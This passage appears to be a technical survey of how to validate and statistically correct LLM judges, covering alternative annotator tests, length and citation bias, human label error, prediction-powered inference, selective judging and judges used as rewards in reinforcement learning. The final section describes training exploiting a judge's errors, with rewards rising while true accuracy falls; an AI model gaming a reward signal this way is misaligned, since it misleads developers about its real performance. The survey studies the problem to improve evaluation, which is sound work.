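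Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Two of the models could not read images, so the results for the two image tasks cover only four models. The table gives the results with a plain prompt.

| Dataset | What people did | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Named the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assessed emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
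| MT-Bench | Compared two conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answered questions about climate articles | 4 trained workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Labelled sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Inferred a review's star rating | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rated summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Rated the quality of prompts | 13 trained workers | 2 of 6 |
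| Lesion | Scored features of skin lesions | 6 trained workers | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Described abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

When the prompt included four labelled examples, two models also passed on SummEval, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset on which no model passed. The models did best at judging the sentiment of reviews, where people mostly agree. Results also varied within a dataset. On LGBTeen, every model did well at assessing whether a reply was sensitive, but all failed on four of the ten aspects, mostly those that needed emotional or contextual understanding. A pass on overall "quality" therefore does not mean a judge can replace people on each aspect.

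A judge can also do well on the test by often giving the most common label. On one aspect of SummEval, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B also gave it very often and got 0.87 on the test's average measure. The other models gave it only about 30% of the time and got about 0.45. Yet over the whole dataset, Mistral's scores correlated only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

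They also prove that the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority label, or the average if the labels are scores. The test therefore suits only the first of the three aims, and it gives a judge no credit for faithfully reporting a 60–40 split.

### Sparse labels and smaller groups

The original test needs the same people to label every output, which is often impractical. Its three creators and their colleagues remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). They draw three human labels for each output, replace one with the judge's, and measure how much agreement changes across the whole sample. They use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle any number of raters. The judge passes if disagreement, defined as one minus alpha, rises by no more than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with three human labels, it must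 be at least 0.56 after the replacement.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17. The task mattered more than the prompt. For judgments of persuasiveness, the human raters' alpha was 0.31, and including any of the models lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18.

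One dataset asks people to name the object in a small photograph, so it has correct answers that don't depend on the raters. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer, but it cannot show that the test works for matters of taste.

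A pass means little when the human raters barely agree with one another. If their alpha is 0.05, the 10% rule lets alpha fall to about −0.05. A judge that answered at random would lower it only to about 0.02, so it could pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human raters' alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below this level, including those on images, video and speech.

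A judge can also match people in general but not a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot replies, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all raters. They repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters. A stricter version of the test, for developers who want a judge to preserve the spread of opinion, also fails a judge for making the labels agree too much.

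### Judges that overlook relevant changes

Agreement with human raters does not show which qualities of an answer a judge is responding to. If people prefer longer answers, a judge that only measures length will agree with them fairly often. An instrument has construct validity when it measures the quality it is supposed to measure, rather than something that often accompanies it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this by editing scientific claims. The judges had to decide whether a claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits made a claim broader or more certain, for example by changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins". Others changed only the formatting, the word order or the level of formality. Three people read each pair without knowing which sentence was the edited one, and the researchers kept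 only the edits that most of them read as intended. This left 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones. They then measured

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{irrelevant edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{relevant edit})$$

A perfect judge has an S and an R of 1. A judge that always gives the same verdict also has an S of 1, but its R is 0. Across seven judges, the average S was 0.945 and the average R was 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an S of 0.917 and an R of 0.561, while Llama 4 Scout had an S of 0.979 and an R of 0.093. Judges detected broader claims more often (38%) than more certain ones (26%), and detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" 21% of the time.

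S is high partly because Chen and colleagues set the cut-off between verdicts on each judge's graded scores so that S would be at least 0.90. A different cut-off would have raised R and lowered S. Some changes may also have shifted a judge's score without moving it past the cut-off. The important result is therefore the low R at a fixed level of stability. The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. Still, many studies of judge bias measure only whether irrelevant changes affect the verdict, and a judge can do very well on these tests while missing most of what it should detect.

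Chen and colleagues also tested the labels that developers use to validate judges. They trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a dataset prefers from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |
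| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

To try to prevent this, RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers, so the shorter answer is the right choice in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench did best because it shows each pair in several styles.

This is why high agreement can mislead. A judge that matched 67% of MT-Bench votes would have done no better than a program that understood nothing. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how far human raters' agreement exceeds that of the best such program, since only agreement within that range is evidence of judgment. The MT-Bench result does not prove that the voters were superficial, however, because longer answers may have won by explaining more. We can't tell from the votes alone whether voters preferred the fuller explanation or just the length.

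### Correcting for length

The same ambiguity limits attempts to remove length bias from a judge. The usual method models the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ its length, $c$ the judge's liking for length, $\kappa$ its liking for whichever answer comes first, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. The developer estimates $c$ from many comparisons and removes its effect.

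Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone cannot provide this estimate. Suppose a judge prefers a detailed answer ($x$ = 1) to a brief one ($x$ = 0) 73% of the time, regardless of their order. The sum in brackets must then be 1. The detailed answer may be better by 1 with no length bias, or the two may be equally good with a bias of 1. More comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, because adding any amount to the quality of every detailed answer and subtracting it from $c$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In data from real judges, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$. Comparisons can be used to estimate position bias because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

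In practice, the correction assumes that quality and length are unrelated. It improved results on LLMBar, where some wrong answers are deliberately polished, but made them worse on SummEval and Nectar, where longer answers tend to be better. In simulations, it began to make results worse once the correlation between quality and length exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

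Whether to correct for a judge's bias toward elaborate answers also depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues had judges look for the five best of 30 answers in a test designed so that quality and elaboration were unrelated. The correction helped five inexpensive judges find between 1 and 1.6 more of the five, but made no difference for the strongest models. Counting words is not enough to detect the bias. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, yet the judges marked down answers padded with obvious filler.

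A developer can check the assumption by having trusted people rate at least ten answers and applying the correction only if it brings the judge closer to their ratings. The developer can also write the same content at two lengths. Quality is then equal by design, so any preference between the two versions must come from their length.

### Telling a judge to ignore citations

Many developers try to remove a bias by telling the judge to ignore its cause. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested such instructions on source labels and other signs of citation. They first added these signs to one of two answers with the same content. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash preferred it about half the time. Added length did not explain the preference.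 Labels that named a source had the strongest effect.

Stricter prompts removed the bias but also made the judges call more ties. A tie is correct when both answers have the same content, and reasonable when people see little difference between them. In another set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the reasoning. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of those pairs. Under strict instructions, the judges called ties on many pairs like these, some of them even before the prompt reached its strictest form. The judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, so a developer who tested only for bias and obvious errors would not have noticed the mistaken ties.

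Zhao and colleagues had more success with two separate steps. A model first rewrites both answers in a common format without citations, keeping the reasoning and noting any gaps in it, and the judge then compares the rewritten versions. The judges chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases, but each comparison required an extra model call. Readers of research reports need citations to check the claims, so removing them would also remove part of what the judge should assess.

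### When people are wrong or change their minds

All of these comparisons rely on human labels, which can be poor even when a question has a correct answer. In earlier work, annotators often missed factual errors planted in long answers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar problem in mathematics. They asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test whether a model's answers to 40 competition questions were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. The difference is small for a study of this size, but the explanations clearly did not help much.

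If labels are right 83.6% of the time, a perfect judge will appear 83.6% accurate. A judge that is right 90% of the time will appear about 77% accurate if its errors are independent of the students' errors. If it makes the same mistakes as the students, it will appear more accurate than it is. Weak raters also make the alternative annotator test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues advise developers to report how well the raters agree and to use a small allowance when agreement is low.

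A single careful rater can also apply different standards at different times. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine software professionals use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade outputs, and picks the automatic checks that best match those grades. The task was to find well-known people and organisations in 100 tweets. As they graded, some participants changed what a criterion meant or added new ones, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. While grading, one participant discovered rules that were not in the original instructions, and another said that users should have to read at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria. Several wanted to change earlier grades.

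When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study had only nine participants, each working for up to 40 minutes, so it can't establish how common criteria drift is. But drift can make an accurate judge look inaccurate. Suppose a developer grades 100 outputs, changes a rule after the first 30, and would now grade 10 of those 30 differently. If the developer keeps the original grades, a judge that follows the new rule perfectly will appear to be wrong on 10% of the outputs.

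Developers therefore need to grade a first batch of outputs to discover their criteria, write the criteria down, and grade that batch again. They can then test the judge on new outputs that they grade after fixing the criteria. If they change the criteria later, the old grades no longer reflect the criteria the judge should apply.

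## The statistics of correcting a judge with human labels

A developer who has labeled a sample of outputs by fixed criteria can use those labels to test the judge and to correct its scores. The corrections assume that the human labels are correct, so they cannot fix labels that reflect the wrong standard.

### From the judge's score to the true share

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a model's outputs. To find the true share of good outputs, $\theta$, a developer can work backwards from the earlier formula for the share that a judge accepts. With $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity, that formula becomes

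$$p = (q_1+q_0-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0)$$

Subtracting $1-q_0$ from both sides and dividing by the Youden index, $J = q_1+q_0-1$, gives the corrected score:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 accepts 70% of outputs, the estimated share of good outputs is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.714. Out of 1,000 outputs, 714 would then be good. The judge would accept 643 of those and 57 of the 286 bad ones, for a total of 700, which matches the 70% acceptance rate.

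Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to judges and point out that raw scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. The judge in the example would score a model at 34% if 20% of its outputs were good, and at 86.5% if 95% were good. Its raw score is correct only when two thirds of a model's outputs are good.

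### The margin of error

The corrected score is uncertain because the developer has to estimate three things from samples: the judge's acceptance rate, its sensitivity and its specificity. Lee and colleagues combine them as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and the calibration set contains $m_1$ truly good and $m_0$ truly bad outputs. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that keep the interval accurate when the calibration set is small.

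If the judge grades 10,000 outputs and the calibration set has 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the corrected score is 0.714 ± 0.069. A developer who ignored the judge's errors would report 0.70 ± 0.009, a much narrower interval that excludes the true value. Running the judge on more outputs would barely narrow the corrected interval, because the 10,000 verdicts account for about 3% of the corrected score's variance.

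The interval widens as J falls because the formula divides the score, including any chance error in it, by J. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.60, J is 0.30, and the margin for the same model grows from 0.069 to 0.23.

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did. They also tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the human ones, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

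### Dividing the labels

The two kinds of calibration output do not contribute equally to the variance, so an even split is not always best. Lee and colleagues show that for an accurate judge the interval is shortest when

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

In the example this ratio is 0.61, so a calibration set of 200 should have about 76 bad outputs and 124 good ones. Here, this split reduces the margin only slightly, from 0.069 to 0.066. The developer can get initial estimates of the error rates from a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind.

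This rule divides outputs by their true label, which nobody knows until a person has graded them. Dividing them by the judge's verdict instead, such as by labeling 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs, distorts both error rates because the sample contains too many rejected outputs. In the example, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 0.79 instead of 0.90, and its specificity 0.90 instead of 0.80.

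Human labels are still useful when outputs are chosen by the judge's verdict, provided the developer calculates the share of good outputs separately for accepted and rejected outputs. About 92% of the accepted outputs and 24% of the rejected ones are good. The judge accepts 70% of outputs, so the estimated share of good outputs overall is 0.70 × 0.918 + 0.30 × 0.238 = 0.714. The usual rule is to label more outputs from a group that is larger or more evenly split between good and bad. Here that means labeling about 120 accepted and 80 rejected outputs, which gives a margin of error of 0.045.

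A developer could also ignore the judge and report the share of good outputs among 200 randomly chosen ones. The margin would be 0.063, slightly smaller than the corrected score's. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score is more precise. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J has to be above about 0.71, and the model's true share of good outputs can't be too close to 0% or 100%. At a J of 0.80, for example, that share must be between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

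### Prediction-powered inference

The corrected score wastes information, since it uses the calibration set only to learn the judge's error rates. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones under evaluation, they are also direct evidence of how good the model is. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses both. It takes the judge's average score and adds the average amount by which the judge was wrong on the labelled outputs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it as

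$$\hat\theta_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict (1 for good, 0 for bad), $s$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of outputs with only a verdict, and $n$ is the number with both. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 others, people accept 144 and the judge accepts 141. The judge's acceptance rate on those 200 is too low by 3/200, or 0.015, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 + 0.015 = 0.715.

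A later version, PPI++, lets the developer decide how far to rely on the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \bar s + \lambda\,(\bar p_{\text{all}} - \bar p_{\text{labelled}})$$

This estimator starts from the average human label, $\bar s$, and adjusts it if the judge accepts a different share of all outputs than of the labelled ones. A weight $\lambda$ scales the adjustment. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels, and is about 0.67 in the example. For a judge with a J of 0, the best weight is 0, so the estimate is no worse than one from the human labels alone.

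The table compares the methods for the judge in the example, with 10,000 verdicts and 200 human labels.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Corrected score, with 100 good and 100 bad outputs | ±6.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | ±5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±4.6 points |

The last method is as precise as using about 375 human labels without a judge. But its labels must come from the same mix of outputs that the judge is grading. Suppose 50% of the new outputs are good, but the developer took the labels from an easier set in which 75% were good. With a weight of 1, the method would give an estimate of 57.5%. The corrected score would still be 50% on average if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets.

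### Using one model's labels for another

Labeling one model's outputs and using the resulting error rates to correct every other model's score can make one model falsely appear better than another if the judge's error rates differ between them. A developer may want to reuse the error rates this way because the corrected score does not depend on the share of good outputs in the calibration set. In the following example, models A and B are equally good, but the judge more often marks B's bad outputs as good.

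| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good outputs | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Raw score | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 0.70 | 0.70 |

B leads by 6 points in the raw scores, and the shared correction widens the gap to 8.6 points because it divides by A's J of 0.70. With a J of 0.30, the same raw gap would become 20 points. Collecting more verdicts from the judge would not correct the error, and it would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

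Judges do vary like this. On CodeJudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 20 points more accurate on one model's programs than on another's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) studied the problem on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose true accuracy was known. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

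| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction showed a large and apparently certain lead for the weaker model. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma carried almost no information. Separate labels removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. Even PPI++ overstated Gemma's lead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar results.

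The mathematics result is more worrying in practice because a routine check might have missed the problem. The judge's J was 0.40 on one model and 0.52 on the other, and the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced a false winner. An interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing labels is safe, because the calibration set may be too small to detect a difference.

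PPI++ does not remove the need for separate labels. Fiedler proves that if a developer uses it with another model's labels, the estimate is right on average only with a weight of 1/J, and that weight turns the estimate back into the corrected score. Checking whether the judge treats two models alike also requires labels from both, which cancels much of the saving from sharing labels.

Fiedler proposes seven rules for reports that rely on a judge:

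1. State what the score estimates and whether it is raw or corrected.
2. Treat the score of one model and the comparison of two models as separate tasks, since a comparison needs stronger assumptions.
3. Give the size of the calibration set and say whether the models shared it.
4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of chance variation they cover. In a comparison, keep each question's two answers together when resampling.
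5. Report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. In a comparison, also report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
7. If J is low or differs between the models, make a weaker claim. Do not pick whichever method gives the most favourable result.

The evidence for these rules comes from simulations and a few benchmark subjects, so it does not show how often shared labels produce a false winner. The fifth and sixth rules matter most because following them would have given clear warning in biology.

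### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

Labelling every model separately is expensive, so it matters how many labels a judge can save. Dorner and colleagues prove that even unlimited verdicts make each human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels. In the earlier example $\rho^2$ is 0.48, so the limit is 1.9. They then prove that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the model under evaluation is right. A judge that is no better than the model can therefore at most halve the number of labels needed.

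To see why, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of its answers. In the most useful case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers, and its ten errors are all rejections of good answers. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and people have to label outputs to find out how common these are. The limit on the labeling saved is a factor of 1.8 in this case and approaches 2 as the model and the judge become more accurate. The judge saves less if some of its errors are wrong answers that it accepted.

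The theorem assumes that each output is either good or bad, that people label a random sample, and that the method is right on average. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs. This last condition describes a judge that is "no better" than the model only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. When judging is much easier, the limit may not apply. For example, a judge with an expert's reference answer can grade answers to questions that it could not solve. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit for judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to three quarters of the labels.

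The savings in practice were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench. Judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when they were leading models grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly more than doubled the value of the labels when it graded Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate, but not when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

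An uncorrected judge that is weaker than the models it evaluates can rank them in reverse. Suppose the judge answers yes-or-no questions itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. Suppose also that every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. The judge marks those additional correct answers wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues show that without further assumptions, even 99% agreement on every model guarantees the right order only for models more than 2 percentage points apart.

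### Accepting a little bias for a smaller error

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one case, especially with few labels. Some methods therefore accept a small bias if it reduces the typical error.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the labelled outputs to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. If people found 20 bad outputs and the judge rejected 16 of them, the range for its specificity is about 0.67 to 0.87. The method then finds the true share, sensitivity and specificity that together best explain all the labels and verdicts, considering only error rates inside these ranges. This prevents the much larger number of unlabelled outputs from pulling the error rates to implausible values.

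On data about toxic comments and unsafe replies, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same benefit as having 10% more labels. A version that splits the outputs into groups by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. With many labels, a bound fixed at the wrong value increases the overall error, because its bias remains while chance errors shrink. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by narrowing the ranges as labels accumulate, but their proofs cover only fixed error rates, not ranges estimated from the same labels.

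Developers can also choose more carefully which outputs people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. Several other models first score all the outputs. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one where the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement across all the outputs. People label only that subset. Over 15 datasets, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a single random subset, and the same precision took 32.5% fewer labels. The method relies on the other models disagreeing with the judge in much the same way people do. It also helps less with simply deciding whether a judge is good enough to use, where it beat random selection in 65% of comparisons.

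### Accepting only confident verdicts

A corrected score describes a whole set of outputs, but it doesn't tell the developer which verdicts to trust. Selective judging does this by accepting a verdict only if the judge is confident enough, with a threshold that keeps errors among accepted verdicts below a chosen level. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold as follows:

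1. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each item in a calibration set with human labels.
2. The developer starts with a very high threshold and counts how many of the verdicts above it are wrong.
3. From this count, the developer calculates an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. The developer lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds the chosen level.

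The invented figures below use a calibration set of 500 and an upper bound that holds with 95% confidence.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 9.6% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 12.2% |

A developer who can tolerate 10% errors should choose 0.90. The observed error at 0.85 is also below 10%, but that could be luck. Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people on pairs of summaries and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's threshold by observed error met the target in only 47.5% of splits. The full method, set to meet the target at least 90% of the time, met it in 90.8% of splits. It accepted verdicts on 56% of the pairs.

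The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the judge will abstain more often. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's own probabilities greatly overstated its agreement with people. They got better confidence scores by prompting the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different person, and averaging the probabilities. This halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) object that the method relies on errors becoming steadily rarer as confidence rises, which may not be true. They train a separate model to estimate confidence.

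When a cheap judge abstains because it is uncertain, Jung and colleagues pass the case to a more expensive judge. Each judge has its own threshold. On Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. The cascade decided 63% of the pairs and met its target of 85% agreement on those, with cheaper models supplying more than four fifths of the verdicts. People agreed with one another less often on the pairs it left undecided (82%, compared with 90% on the others), so sending those pairs to a single person would not settle many of them.

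For factual questions, the judge may be unsure only because it lacks evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, August 2026) lets the judge search the web in such cases and give a second verdict, which has to pass its own threshold. If the judge is still unsure, it abstains and flags the answer for a person. *SCOPE*, by the same researchers, lets users choose an acceptable error rate for pairwise verdicts.

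Search let the judge settle a much larger share of answers. With an error limit of 20%, Qwen3-8B settled 7% of the answers on the Natural Questions dataset from memory and 82% with search. The table shows the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were settled by Qwen3-14B, the largest judge tested.

| Error limit | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 5% | 89% | 26% |
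| 15% | 98% | 56% | 100% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 81% | 100% | 86% |

At a limit of 5%, no judge settled more than 21% of the answers on any dataset. These judges were small, and stronger ones would probably settle more. But the results show that a guarantee can hold and still be of little use because the judge abstains on most answers.

The average error stayed within the limit for every combination of judge, model and dataset, and again when Badshah and colleagues repeated the web searches for two of the datasets three months later and got many different pages. However, their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the method tries many pairs and keeps the one that lets the judge decide the most answers. They offer a stricter version that accounts for trying many pairs. The labels in the main tests came from a 7-billion-parameter model that compared each answer with a reference,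 so the guarantee is about agreement with that model. No person reviewed the answers on which the judge abstained.

Both guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested their method on answers from models that were not in the calibration set, and it met its target more than 90% of the time. This does not prove that it would do so for a very different model. The guarantees also apply only to the average over all accepted verdicts, so errors may be much more common on one type of question.

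Dorner and colleagues warn that abstaining can distort comparisons between models. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. If the judge abstains on all the hard questions, the model appears 90% accurate instead of 70%, even if all the judge's other verdicts are correct. To score a model fairly, the developer also needs labels for a random sample of the cases where the judge abstained.

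## Training experiments that use the judge as the reward

A judge's mistakes distort the scores of the finished models it evaluates, but they also change the model being trained when the judge's verdicts are the reward in reinforcement learning, because training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose a judge rejects 99% of the bad outputs in a fixed test set. If the 1% it accepts share a feature that the model can learn to produce, training can make that feature common, and the judge may end up accepting most of the bad outputs the model writes.

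Accuracy on fixed outputs only roughly predicts how well a judge will train a model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left a model worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. In another study, a checker that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points more than Math-Verify did. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with a fine-tuned judge, the rewards rose from about step 450 while the model's true accuracy fell.

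### How random errors scale the learning signal

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, the judge gives each a reward $r_i$, and the training compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

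A judge's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature, such as the format. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze the effect of random errors. If the judge has sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, right answers earn an average reward of $q_1$ and wrong ones earn $1-q_0$. The difference is the Youden index, $J$, so the average advantage is higher for right answers than for wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

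Suppose half the model's answers are right. A perfect judge gives right answers an advantage of 1/0.5, or 2. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 gives them 0.70/0.497, or 1.41, so the model learns about 30% more slowly. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Training eliminates wrong answers if $J$ is positive and makes them dominate if $J$ is negative. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts without improving. If the model never gets a question right, the share of wrong answers, $p$, is 1, and the model cannot learn even from a perfect judge.

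Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with different rates of reward error, and the model switched from learning to unlearning at a $J$ of about zero, as predicted. The theory also implies that random errors only slow learning down, but real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can lower the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in these experiments reached 20.8% accuracy with clean rewards. With a $J$ of 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

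### Learning with 40% of rewards reversed

Reversing a share $f$ of all rewards makes $J$ equal to $1-2f$. With 40% reversed, $J$ is 0.2, so a model should still learn. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

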